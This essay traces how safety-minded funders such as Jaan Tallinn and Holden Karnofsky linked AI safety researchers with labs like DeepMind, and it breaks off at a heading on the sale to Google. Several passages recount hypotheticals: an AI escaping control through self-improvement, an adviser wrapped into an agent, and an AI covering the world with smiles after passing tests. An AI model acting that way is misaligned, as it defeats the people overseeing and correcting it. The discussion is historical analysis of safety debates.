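# Safety-minded investors and philanthropists as connectors between AI safety researchers and AI developers

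## Who connects AI safety researchers with AI companies, and by what means?

Since about 2009, a handful of wealthy or well-connected people have acted as connectors between the AI safety community and frontier labs, using their standing with both to pass ideas, people or money between them. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, nonprofits and donors who work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. Frontier labs are the companies, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, that build the most capable AI systems. Connectors have bought shares in the labs, made grants to them, sat on their boards and talked privately with their founders, mostly in the hope of making the labs more careful.

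### Little money and less standing

In 2009 hardly anyone in a university or a technology company worked on the possibility that a machine more capable than people could escape human control. The best-known group that did was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a Californian nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its leading thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had no university degree and published mostly on blogs. SIAI's staff told Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the institute spent about $500,000 a year and paid Yudkowsky about $80,000. It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal.

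SIAI's staff told Karnofsky they had no immediate plans for more money. The institute lacked standing more than funds. Karnofsky agreed with the staff that badly designed AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he saw no patents, no products and few publications outside philosophy, and the people best placed to judge SIAI's arguments mostly ignored them. His own organisation, GiveWell, had come to the subject indirectly, when readers asked for its opinion of SIAI. Its *Singularity Summit* (2010) relied on only two blogs and a conversation with the institute's president.

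On Halloween 2009, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind the following year, gave a talk on "Machine Super Intelligence" at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, counted an audience of 50. Legg also worried about safety, and that year he proposed a way for investors to fund work on it. He thought a bet on one provably correct design would almost certainly fail, and preferred a kind of venture capital company for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can). The company would back several teams, drop those that stalled and develop safety ideas in the background. Once a team came close to AGI, the company would turn to making the leading design safe.

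### How Jaan Tallinn became a funder

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, came closest to filling that role. He had helped write the file-sharing program Kazaa and was a founding engineer of Skype. In an April 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he recalled finding Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008, while he was still at Skype and looking for something to do next. About a thousand essays were scattered through a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Tallinn wrote software to put them in chronological order, annotate the links and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. He then sent Yudkowsky a cold email, and they met in 2009. Tallinn left the meeting convinced that he had to act.

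Tallinn told an audience at Effective Altruism Global (2018), a conference for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, that he was persuaded by an argument about recursive self-improvement. As the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965, an AI that can improve its own design becomes better at improving designs, so each round of improvement speeds up the next, and people may lose the chance to switch it off. According to SIAI's staff, Tallinn then spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal, found none and became a donor. The staff told this story to a sceptic they hoped to impress, so it may be somewhat embellished.

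Tallinn was worried about AI before he bought shares in AI companies, which matters for interpreting his later career. He met Yudkowsky a year before DeepMind existed, and SIAI's staff were already naming him as a donor in early 2011. These dates count against the account in Kahn (2020), *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, that Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind first prompted his concern.

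Tallinn's support soon proved useful to SIAI. When its staff mentioned his name, Karnofsky replied that a conversation with Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind. They spoke by telephone that May, joined by Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later. In the transcript edited by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and said he knew of only two to five research groups that took safety seriously. As a lifelong programmer, he vouched for the intelligence of SIAI's people. Amodei doubted the picture of AGI as a bomb that someone had to defuse, because there might be no bomb, or well-meant tinkering might set it off. Karnofsky suggested that an AI could answer questions without ever acting. In the emails that followed, Tallinn said he hoped to discuss that argument with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom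 the next week.

Tallinn's reputation got the argument only a long and serious hearing from Karnofsky, who was not persuaded. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* reproduces remarks in which Karnofsky praised Tallinn's thoughtfulness but said he still disagreed with SIAI about how to make AI "friendly".

### The other connectors

Karnofsky later changed his mind about the importance of AI risk and became a connector himself. He led Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell's work with two donors, and joined OpenAI's board in 2017 when Open Philanthropy made a grant to the lab. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

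The two donors were Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune co-founding Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. They set out to give away most of that fortune and became the largest funders of AI safety work. Their grantmaker has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

Thiel was SIAI's biggest donor, invested in DeepMind through his venture firm Founders Fund, and was one of OpenAI's first backers. He has since become a harsh public critic of the safety movement.

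Elon Musk was also an early investor in DeepMind. In 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped found, and that December he co-founded OpenAI. In 2023 he started his own competing lab, xAI.

Tallinn co-founded another safety organisation, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, about two years before the Future of Life Institute was founded. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round.

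### Why trust on both sides gives a person power

Sociologists call this kind of go-between a broker and have studied brokers in settings far from AI. Ronald Burt of the University of Chicago uses "structural hole" to mean a gap between groups that little information crosses. *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) uses a diagram of two people, Robert and James, to explain the advantage of bridging such a gap. Each has seven contacts. James's all belong to one close-knit group, so they tend to know and think the same things. Robert's come from three groups and do not know one another, so he hears a wider range of news, hears it earlier, and gets practice in explaining one group to another.

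Burt then looked at managers in a large American electronics company. Those whose contacts spanned the gaps between groups had higher pay, better evaluations and more promotions. They were also more likely to voice ideas and less likely to have them dismissed, and senior management rated their ideas more highly. Some of this correlation may run backwards, since managers whom the bosses already admire get more chances to meet people. Still, the finding is relevant to SIAI, whose trouble in 2011 was being dismissed. The position benefits the broker, whatever happens to the groups on either side. Burt notes that brokers have also prospered in organised crime and in corporate scandals such as Enron's.

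What can a broker actually do with it? Burt lists four things, starting with the simplest:

- **Tell each group what the other wants and what stands in its way.** Tallinn reported in 2011 that the AI developers he had spoken to did not necessarily know about the safety problem.
- **Carry a useful practice across.** Tallinn hoped at the time for "tripwires", concealed mechanisms that would shut down an AI that behaved unexpectedly. A connector could take such a device from a nonprofit to a company.
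- **Draw an analogy.** In 2018 Tallinn was presenting AI as an environmental risk, on the grounds that all humans need the same narrow range of conditions and an AI has no reason to preserve them.
- **Combine the ideas of both groups into something new.** Legg's venture fund with a safety programme attached would have been a case.

In 1989 the sociologists Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez sorted brokers into five types according to the groups that they and the people they connect belong to. Chaudhary and Warner's *Introduction to Social Network Research* defines each type. A coordinator links two members of his own group, and a consultant links two members of a group he doesn't belong to. A liaison links two groups and belongs to neither. A gatekeeper controls what comes into his own group from outside, and a representative speaks for his group to outsiders.

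The William T. Grant Foundation considers advocacy easiest for a representative, because she shares the goals of the people she speaks for and has direct contact with those who must act. One example is a local leader in a farming district who tells the county agricultural office about a pest outbreak. The staff all know she shares the farmers' interests, so they can discount what she says accordingly.

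Suppose the same woman now takes a job in the office while keeping her farm. She learns the budget, her colleagues trust her, and she can write the pest programme herself. But when the office has to choose between protecting the farmers' fields and keeping to its spending limits, neither side knows which she will favour. Gould and Fernandez's scheme does not cover her case, because it puts every person in exactly one group.

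*Structural Folds* (Vedres and Stark, 2010) calls people like her "multiple insiders" and the overlap where she stands a "structural fold". Using the names of 72,766 managers and board members at the 1,696 largest Hungarian companies between 1987 and 2001, the study found that business groups with more of these overlaps increased their revenue faster but were also more likely to break up. Hungarian companies after communism are very different from AI labs, so the finding is only suggestive, but it fits the farmer's predicament, in which familiarity with both sides is productive but puts a strain on both.

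A safety donor who joins a lab's board to press the safety community's concerns begins as a representative. One who owns a large stake in the lab and funds nonprofits that criticise it is a multiple insider, and people on each side have reason to ask where his interests lie. The review *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks* concludes from the theory that a connector loses the advantage of his position if people stop trusting him. Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom (2011), in *Stabilizing brokerage*, describe brokerage in general as a fragile relationship. A connector can also become unnecessary once a lab employs its own safety researchers, who can talk to their friends in the nonprofits directly.

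### What each channel gives its holder

Connectors have used six main channels, which differ in whether they offer a vote, information, bargaining power, or only the chance to be heard. The table separates board members from board observers, whose rights are much weaker.

| Channel | Vote | Information | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning shares | Usually on electing directors and on major deals, in proportion to the holding | Basic accounts, and more if the contract provides for it | Greatest before the money changes hands |
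| Board seat | Yes, including on hiring and firing the chief executive | Full board papers | Continuous, as one voice among several |
| Board observer | No | Most board papers and discussions | Persuasion only |
| Grant | No, unless the agreement adds a board seat | Progress reports | Before signing, and again at renewal |
| Lending reputation | No | Little | The option of withdrawing support in public |
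| Introducing and convening | No | Whatever people say in the room | Choosing whom to invite |
| Private conversation | No | Whatever the other person chooses to share | A hearing |

A young company raises money in funding rounds, in which it creates new shares and sells them at an agreed price. The lead investor negotiates the price and other terms and often supplies a large part of the money, and the other investors mostly accept these terms. A lead investor who cares about safety therefore has the most leverage in the weeks before signing, when the company needs the money and can still change its rules to get it. After signing, the investor has only the rights in the contract.

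Those rights also shrink as the company issues new shares, which investors call dilution. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for new shares in a company worth $40 million before the deal. The investor then owns 20% of a $50 million company. If new shares make up a quarter of the total after the next round, the stake falls to 15%. After three such rounds it is 0.20 × 0.75³, or about 8.4%. The stake may be worth far more in dollars, because the share price usually rises from round to round, but if each share carries one vote, the investor has lost more than half of his voting weight. Some investors negotiate a right to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep their percentage, which costs more each time. Frontier labs need enormous sums for computing, so an early backer who does not keep investing should expect heavy dilution.

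A board seat gives its holder a vote on the company's largest decisions and access to its confidential papers. The law also requires directors to be loyal to the company, so a director who learns something alarming at a board meeting cannot simply pass it to a campaigning nonprofit. Tallinn explained on Manifold that he turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw a conflict of interest that would have interfered with his work with the Future of Life Institute. A nonprofit, by contrast, has no shareholders to elect or remove its board, and the board's duty is to the charitable mission. A donor could therefore obtain a vote at OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, without owning shares.

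A board observer has a contractual right to attend board meetings but cannot vote. The company can usually ask observers to leave when sensitive items are discussed. Observers get information early, but it is useful only if they can persuade the people who vote.

**Grants.** Unlike an investment, a grant gives the donor no ownership or financial return, but the donor can attach conditions on how the recipient spends it. Tallinn has both invested in and made grants to the London firm Faculty AI. According to Kahn, Tallinn's investment company held just under 9% of Faculty's shares. Tallinn also gave Faculty cryptocurrency worth about $434,000 in January 2018 and about $316,000 in March 2020 for AI safety research, which the firm might otherwise have done less of. Faculty used the money to hire several specialists.

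How much a grantmaker can ask of a recipient depends on how badly the recipient needs the money. Thiel provided between a third and a half of SIAI's income in 2011 and could have asked for a good deal. No donor is in that position with a company that raises billions. Tallinn's usual method suited small organisations. He gave seed money to people he thought capable and well-intentioned, and gave more if they stayed and became productive. By 2018 he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects, almost all of them nonprofits. He explained this preference at Effective Altruism Global with a principle from programming, that a system with two targets will not do very well on either. He argued that an organisation pursuing both profit and the good of the world therefore has to trade one against the other, though in 2021 he led the funding round of a company that pursues both.

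Investors and philanthropists can connect researchers with companies through reputation, introductions and private conversation, which cost little and carry no formal rights. Tallinn has described lending his name to arguments he believed but that people would not take seriously from an unknown author. A connector can also introduce a researcher to a founder, though the founder is free to ignore what the researcher says. Private conversation can be the most candid channel, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check because it usually leaves no record. It can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Tallinn said in April 2026 that he had good relations with the heads of the leading AI companies, but that he had not spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for about two years. He also said he does not think he can make a company do something it does not want to do.

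## How do reputation, introductions and private meetings carry safety ideas?

Tallinn has persuaded people to take seriously arguments they had already heard and ignored, though he may not be able to make a company act against its wishes. At Effective Altruism Global, he described his reputation as a brand that he had gained as a side effect of his programming career and could attach to other people's ideas. He first checked an argument as he would check code, looking for bugs and for metaphors that covered missing steps, and lent it his name if he found none. Listeners who could not check the argument themselves could then rely on his judgement as a programmer as well as his fame.

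In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, the philosopher Huw Price (2013) recalled sharing a taxi with Jaan Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone so practical in the software business. Price gave the argument a hearing because of who Tallinn was, but wrote that he had yet to see a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi.

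Price in turn introduced Tallinn to the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who had long warned about the dangers of new technology, especially biotechnology. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he knew Rees, and thought he could connect the two men and their circles. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, where Rees was then master, and the three went on to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Tallinn could not have made this connection so easily by himself, but his fame helped once he was at Cambridge. Price's colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand and thank him for Skype, which kept them in touch with distant grandchildren. Their gratitude had nothing to do with AI, but a famous person's reputation often carries over to subjects on which they have proved nothing.

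Tallinn thought that in 2011 the study of existential risk lacked money, talented researchers and a good reputation. Ten years later, at an anniversary panel that CSER (2021) described, he said the field's reputation had greatly improved, partly thanks to a centre with both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its title. But the founders' fame also caused problems. Lalitha Sundaram, one of the centre's first postdoctoral researchers, recalled press articles in her first week about supermen saving the world. The articles did not match the careful discussions she heard inside the centre, and she worried that people would dismiss it as doom-mongering or a vanity project.

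### The telephone call of May 2011

A few months before the taxi ride, Tallinn's name had a similar effect on Holden Karnofsky. Interviewing SIAI's staff that February, Karnofsky complained that many impressive people spoke at the institute's conferences but few endorsed both its mission and its ability to carry it out. Thiel's support had not convinced him, but when the staff also mentioned Tallinn, he decided his best short-term step was to talk to him.

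Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke on 10 May, and Amodei, Anthropic's future chief executive, joined the call. Karnofsky asked whether SIAI could do anything useful so early, which seemed to him like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet. Tallinn answered that he did not think of AI as an ordinary technical project. He said that with a double-digit chance of everyone dying, he felt like a patient with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if it is a bad time to start.

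Amodei then raised the possibility that, within a few years, a company like Google or Facebook would come up with insights that changed everyone's idea of what an intelligent system was, and that SIAI's work would turn out to be irrelevant. Tallinn granted that this could happen, though he expected such insights from neuroscientists, AGI start-ups and perhaps Google. But he said that to him it was "as though we're trying to defuse a bomb", and with stakes this high he thought a real chance that the work would matter was enough.

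Tallinn argued that even a modest chance of being useful was worth pursuing because the benefit would be enormous. Amodei did not dispute the size of the benefit, and said he understood wanting to be conservative about danger. He objected that SIAI's terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to whatever actually happened, and that work guided by the wrong concepts might even cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. This is a stronger objection than that the risk is small. High stakes are a reason to act only if acting is more likely to help than to harm. If nobody knows which it will do, higher stakes increase the possible harm as much as the possible good.

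Karnofsky took a position between Tallinn and Amodei. He imagined people who knew nothing about bombs facing a real one, with a bomb squad that might or might not be coming, and argued that they would do better to work on something else. Tallinn replied that intelligence was obviously explosive, given what humans had done to the planet in 100,000 years, so the burden of proof was on anyone who thought SIAI's work could not be useful. His reply addresses doubts about whether the danger is real, but not Amodei's doubt that anyone yet knew how to handle it.

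The argument continued by email until 24 June, mostly between Tallinn and Karnofsky. They mostly discussed a hypothetical AGI that Karnofsky imagined working like Google Maps. In his sketch of the program, a loop runs through all possible actions, one function predicts the outcome of each, another scores the outcomes according to what the user wants, and the last line displays the best plan. The program never acts, just as Google Maps never drives the car. Tallinn worried that a system good enough to predict the world might have to do dangerous things to calculate its answers. He also pointed out that someone could easily turn the adviser into an agent by writing a short "master" program. This program would repeatedly query the adviser for the data to send over the internet to reach some goal, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then send it.

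In the emails they published, Karnofsky and Tallinn each conceded a point. Karnofsky agreed that the machine he had in mind would be enormously dangerous in greedy or malicious hands, but said SIAI's research would not help with that. Tallinn accepted that the research would probably be of little use once such a machine existed, but argued that it could still help someone build a safe AI first. By the end, Tallinn had reduced the dispute to the probability that the first AGI would be a harmless adviser that nobody would use to build another kind. He took Karnofsky to be more than 99% sure of this, and put the chance himself at below 10% and probably below 1%.

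Karnofsky said this was close to his intuitions but not exactly his position. He thought it more likely that SIAI's work would be made obsolete by more limited AI systems before anyone built an AGI, or that the whole discussion would look silly in 50 years. He attributed their differences to philosophy and to guesses about how people would behave. Tallinn saw little value in classifying the differences, since they had found a concrete one, though the exchange did not resolve it.

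Private conversation with a well-regarded supporter may even have hurt SIAI in the short run, because it gave a critic, Karnofsky, practice in stating his case. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled discussing the difference between an AI that advises (a "tool") and one that acts (an "agent") with several of the institute's supporters, none of whom gave him a good reason to expect agents. This distinction was one of the main arguments in the long critique of SIAI that he published in 2012.

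### The meeting of October 2013

The conversation nevertheless continued on 27 October 2013, when Karnofsky brought Amodei, by then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, to a meeting with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director of what was now MIRI. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, also attended. Karnofsky said that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was. All five approved a summary of their disagreements, which MIRI (2014) published with a 62-page edited transcript.

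One technical disagreement concerned an AI that is supposed to make people happy. At first it can do so only by getting them to smile, and its programmers watch it succeed 10,000 times. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, and covers the world with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI with such a crude picture of happiness would have failed at simpler tasks long before. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiling and happiness, but its programmers would have mistaken good behaviour in tests for the goal they wanted. He added that a system can't discover a wrong goal the way it discovers a false belief, because a wrong goal doesn't lead to failed predictions.

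The group also argued about who could be persuaded to care about safety, and a connector's usefulness depends on the answer. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing safety results to a project that had already built its AI without them. He wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves. Karnofsky wanted to convince researchers in Steinhardt's field that the danger was real, so that they would be careful and work on the problem. He and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety. Amodei mentioned that NASA took asteroids seriously and that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had worried about synthetic biology even more than he thought justified.

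Amodei and Steinhardt also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to approach academics. They thought a clear description in English would be enough, since academics are trained to turn a problem into mathematics. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before anyone else would take on the rest. In the MIRI transcript, he asks who is working on how to get an AI to pursue the right values when nobody can write them down. Steinhardt says he does not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expects that still to be true in 30 years. Steinhardt then mentions related work in which programs infer a driver's goals from watching him drive. Muehlhauser was puzzled by the argument, because he already spent much of his working day trying to interest academics.

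### The Puerto Rico conference

Fourteen months later, the Future of Life Institute tried something close to Karnofsky's plan. It brought AI developers, academics and people from the safety community to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn, the institute and CSER provided the money and organisational support. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows several choices that made it easier for developers to come:

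- Developers helped to run it. The scientific organising committee had eleven members, among them DeepMind's three founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Google's director of research and a senior researcher from Microsoft.
- The organisers invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. They did not make the conference public until it was over, according to *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a post on the forum LessWrong.
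- The stranger subjects shared the programme with familiar ones. A lawyer or economist could come to talk about self-driving cars or jobs, and the session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction came late on the second full day.
- Each of the two full days left more than two hours after lunch for free time and small discussions on the beach.

Tallinn, Musk, Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks at the session on the intelligence explosion, and Legg and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the subject for a blog audience a few years earlier, was now discussing it in front of Google's chief lawyer, Kent Walker, and some of the best-known researchers in the field. The group photograph also includes Steinhardt, Muehlhauser, the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever and Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on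 mathematical problems.

Some of these people later went to work in the labs. Sutskever and Musk helped found OpenAI that December, and Christiano did safety research there. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the local organisers, joined DeepMind to work on safety. A conference like this makes such moves easier by letting people meet, but these people were obvious candidates and might have ended up in the same jobs anyway. Meeting safety researchers also did not make people less inclined to build advanced AI, since two of the guests helped found OpenAI to do that.

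### The open letter and Musk's $10 million

Shortly after the conference, the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", along with a list of research priorities. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, credited the first drafts to the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and its own researcher Daniel Dewey. More than 5,000 people eventually signed, including DeepMind's founders and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The wording was broad enough for people who doubted Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments to sign, so a signature did not necessarily mean agreement with those arguments. Karnofsky, who was looking for signs of expert opinion, did not read the letter as a clear endorsement of them.

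Musk responded to the letter with $10 million for research grants. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, attributed the gift to the agreement Musk saw among leading researchers, and quoted him saying so. But Musk was already an adviser to CSER, as CSER (2015) noted when it welcomed the gift, and he had invested in DeepMind years before. The letter probably gave him an occasion to act on a worry he already had.

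Nearly 300 applicants competed in the first round. The institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, with $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also solved a timing problem: Musk's money had to go out at $2 million a year for three years, but applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding. A one-year project would use money from the first year and leave its share of the next two unspent. Open Philanthropy added money without this restriction and suggested that some applicants spread their work over a longer period.

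Amodei was by now one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and he helped its programme officer Howie Lempel review the first-round applications for safety research funding. Four years earlier, he had told Tallinn that SIAI's concepts might not apply to anything. Nothing shows that Tallinn's arguments changed his mind, and machine learning had also changed a great deal since 2011. The call and the meeting at least show that Amodei had been arguing about AI safety with Karnofsky and MIRI long before he or Karnofsky had a formal role at a lab.

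Three of the projects were about getting AI systems to learn what people want by observing their behaviour, a version of the problem that Yudkowsky had expected nobody to be working on for another 30 years. Russell and Christiano led projects on learning human values, and MIRI also received a grant. Other winners studied how an AI could explain its decisions, how it could act cautiously in situations its designers had not foreseen, and how people could keep control of autonomous weapons. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced £1 million for Bostrom's institute and CSER, and said the grant would make Bostrom's the largest institute in the world working on the long-term prospect of machines more intelligent than people.

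Some of the money therefore went to organisations in the same small network that had raised it, including one that Tallinn had co-founded. Open Philanthropy attended the review panel's meeting and judged that its members favoured neither the existing safety groups nor mainstream academics. It was less happy that the Future of Life Institute, both its partner and a candidate for its money, had given it too optimistic an estimate of the number of very strong proposals. Some strong teams from leading institutions also withdrew between rounds, perhaps because the application was long and advice to finalists had pushed budgets down. Open Philanthropy thought these withdrawals might partly explain why deep learning, the technique that the frontier labs were using, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

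By 2018 the first round had supported more than 40 papers, according to Krakovna in a Future of Life Institute announcement (2018). The institute used part of the rest of Musk's gift for a second, narrower round on AGI safety and strategy. The number of papers shows that academics did the work, but is little evidence of whether labs used it. Open Philanthropy had warned from the start that it did not expect to be able to judge confidently how well the projects were succeeding.

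### Whose decisions changed?

Karnofsky's change of mind is the best documented. Until 2012, he treated the shortage of impressive endorsements as the most important fact about MIRI. He assumed that such an important subject must have experts, and that they stayed silent because they had strong counterarguments and could not be bothered to give them.

A made-up example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose a donor gives an unfamiliar argument a 20% chance of being correct and believes experts have studied it. He expects them to keep quiet about a correct argument 30% of the time and about a wrong one 90% of the time. Their silence lowers his estimate to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.72), or about 8%. If he learns that they never looked at the argument, their silence is not evidence either way, and he should go back to 20%.

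Karnofsky changed his view in stages. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in MIRI's questions, or afraid of looking unserious, without having definite reasons to reject them. His view changed most dramatically after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and was received much better than Karnofsky had predicted. He paused his organisation's investigation until after the Puerto Rico conference, to which it sent representatives. Their reports were "another major update" and persuaded him that there were no strong hidden counterarguments.

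Karnofsky also gave technical reasons, unrelated to meetings. Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might not be able to see how either worked. Amodei had been right in 2011 that new research could overturn everyone's understanding of AI, and for Karnofsky that research strengthened the case for worrying.

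In March 2015 Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority, and the next year Karnofsky called it an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists. Conversations and conferences had helped persuade the funder, which could then approach labs with money. Karnofsky also became less willing to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence that an argument is wrong, which weakens the case for lending reputation to safety ideas.

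It is much harder to find a lab decision that changed for the same reasons. DeepMind's founders signed the letter and helped plan the Puerto Rico conference, but Legg had been talking about safety since at least 2009, so the conference did not cause his concern. Neither the letter nor the grants obliged a company to do anything. The organisers' promise of confidentiality may have let developers admit worries they would not voice in public, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to learn who persuaded whom. Signatures from respected rivals plausibly made it easier for researchers to ask their companies for time and staff for safety work, but showing this would take evidence from inside the companies.

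The institute held a follow-up private gathering, designed to widen agreement, at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The guests included Musk, Bostrom and Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research. CSER (2017) reported that all three of its founders spoke or sat on panels. The institute then published principles for developing AI responsibly, which nobody had the power to enforce. Tallinn later regretted a contentious principle about human rights because it could automatically prevent Chinese developers, whose agreement he thought essential, from joining.

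At Effective Altruism Global in 2018, Tallinn was pleased that people could now talk publicly about at least some version of AI safety without becoming outcasts. But he thought unemployment was still the weirdest effect of AI that anyone could raise in respectable company. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute took its case to the general public with a letter asking the labs to pause.

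## Did investors worried about safety change DeepMind?

DeepMind was the first frontier lab with shareholders who feared advanced AI, and one of them, Tallinn, also had a vote on its board for two years. These investors do not seem to have changed the company much. Google made promises about safety when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but the founders had asked for them, and the oversight board Google agreed to create met only once.

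### How DeepMind found its first money

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game designer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend from his school days. They wanted to build AGI at a time when few people were interested in AI of any kind. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Ferriss (2026) interviewed Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company, and quoted a passage about David Gammon, the financier who had come closest to investing. Gammon was open to such an odd bet because he saw AGI as a religious search for "God's algorithm".

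The founders also wanted to reach Thiel, who paid for SIAI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Hodson wrote in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak there, mainly to have a minute with Thiel. One of Hassabis's co-founders had met Yudkowsky years earlier, which led to speaking slots at the August 2010 summit. Speakers could expect an invitation to a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco.

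*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel at the party. Hassabis guessed that many of the other guests would be asking for money, so he talked about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. He said that a bishop and a knight have the same value but very different strengths, which creates a deep tension in the game. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and heard their pitch in his kitchen. He and his firm, Founders Fund, agreed to invest £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million. Hodson gives £2 million as the total DeepMind raised, which would mean that 70% of it came from Thiel and his firm.

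DeepMind therefore met Thiel, its first major investor, through the safety community's conference and an introduction from Yudkowsky, the community's best-known pessimist. The introduction helped fund a company whose stated aim was to build the technology Yudkowsky feared, though Hassabis had prepared for a year and might well have found another way to Thiel.

### Why Thiel, Musk and Tallinn invested

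Thiel was SIAI's biggest donor, but he did not invest in DeepMind to slow AI down. At the 2009 summit he said he feared a robot uprising less than a delay in the Singularity, the moment when machines start improving themselves faster than people can follow. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. He also liked unfashionable bets. According to *Book review*, a post about Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, Thiel stopped putting money into DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

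Musk met Hassabis about two years after the party, at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, and showed him around his rocket company, SpaceX. Over lunch, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of this danger until Hassabis alarmed him with it. He soon bought shares in DeepMind to be closer to the technology, some years before he paid for the research grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference.

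Tallinn was already worried about AI safety when he invested in DeepMind. In a 2023 Semafor interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care", meaning that he would take a place in a funding round that would otherwise go to someone who didn't care about safety. He also hoped to steer the companies toward caution.

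Tallinn could have displaced another investor only if someone else would have invested in his place. DeepMind had struggled to find investors in 2010, so some of his money may have added to its funds without keeping anyone out. His hope of steering the company depended on what he could do after he invested.

### Tallinn's two years as a director

*DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, the company's entry in the official British register at Companies House, gives the dates each director joined and left. Tallinn joined on 23 December 2011. Gammon, a director since February, left that day, and Legg and Suleyman joined Hassabis on the board. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund was the fifth director, and Bart Swanson, an executive, became the sixth in June 2013.

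For the first eighteen months, the founders held three of the five board votes. Boards usually decide by majority, so Tallinn and Nosek could not have forced a safety measure on the founders even by voting together, and Nosek's firm, Founders Fund, had invested for different reasons than Tallinn. Investors sometimes negotiate a veto over particular decisions, but Founders Fund was better placed than Tallinn to get one because it had supplied most of the early money.

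That left Tallinn with persuasion. He could question the founders about their plans and introduce them to safety researchers he knew. Private British companies do not publish their board minutes, and there is little on record about how he used these opportunities. He told Hsu, the host of the Manifold podcast, that he had known Hassabis since about 2011 and had a lot of respect for him. He described his general role as trying to catalyse good things rather than coordinating people behind the scenes. If he worked that way at DeepMind, his efforts may have left little record even where they succeeded.

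### The sale to Google

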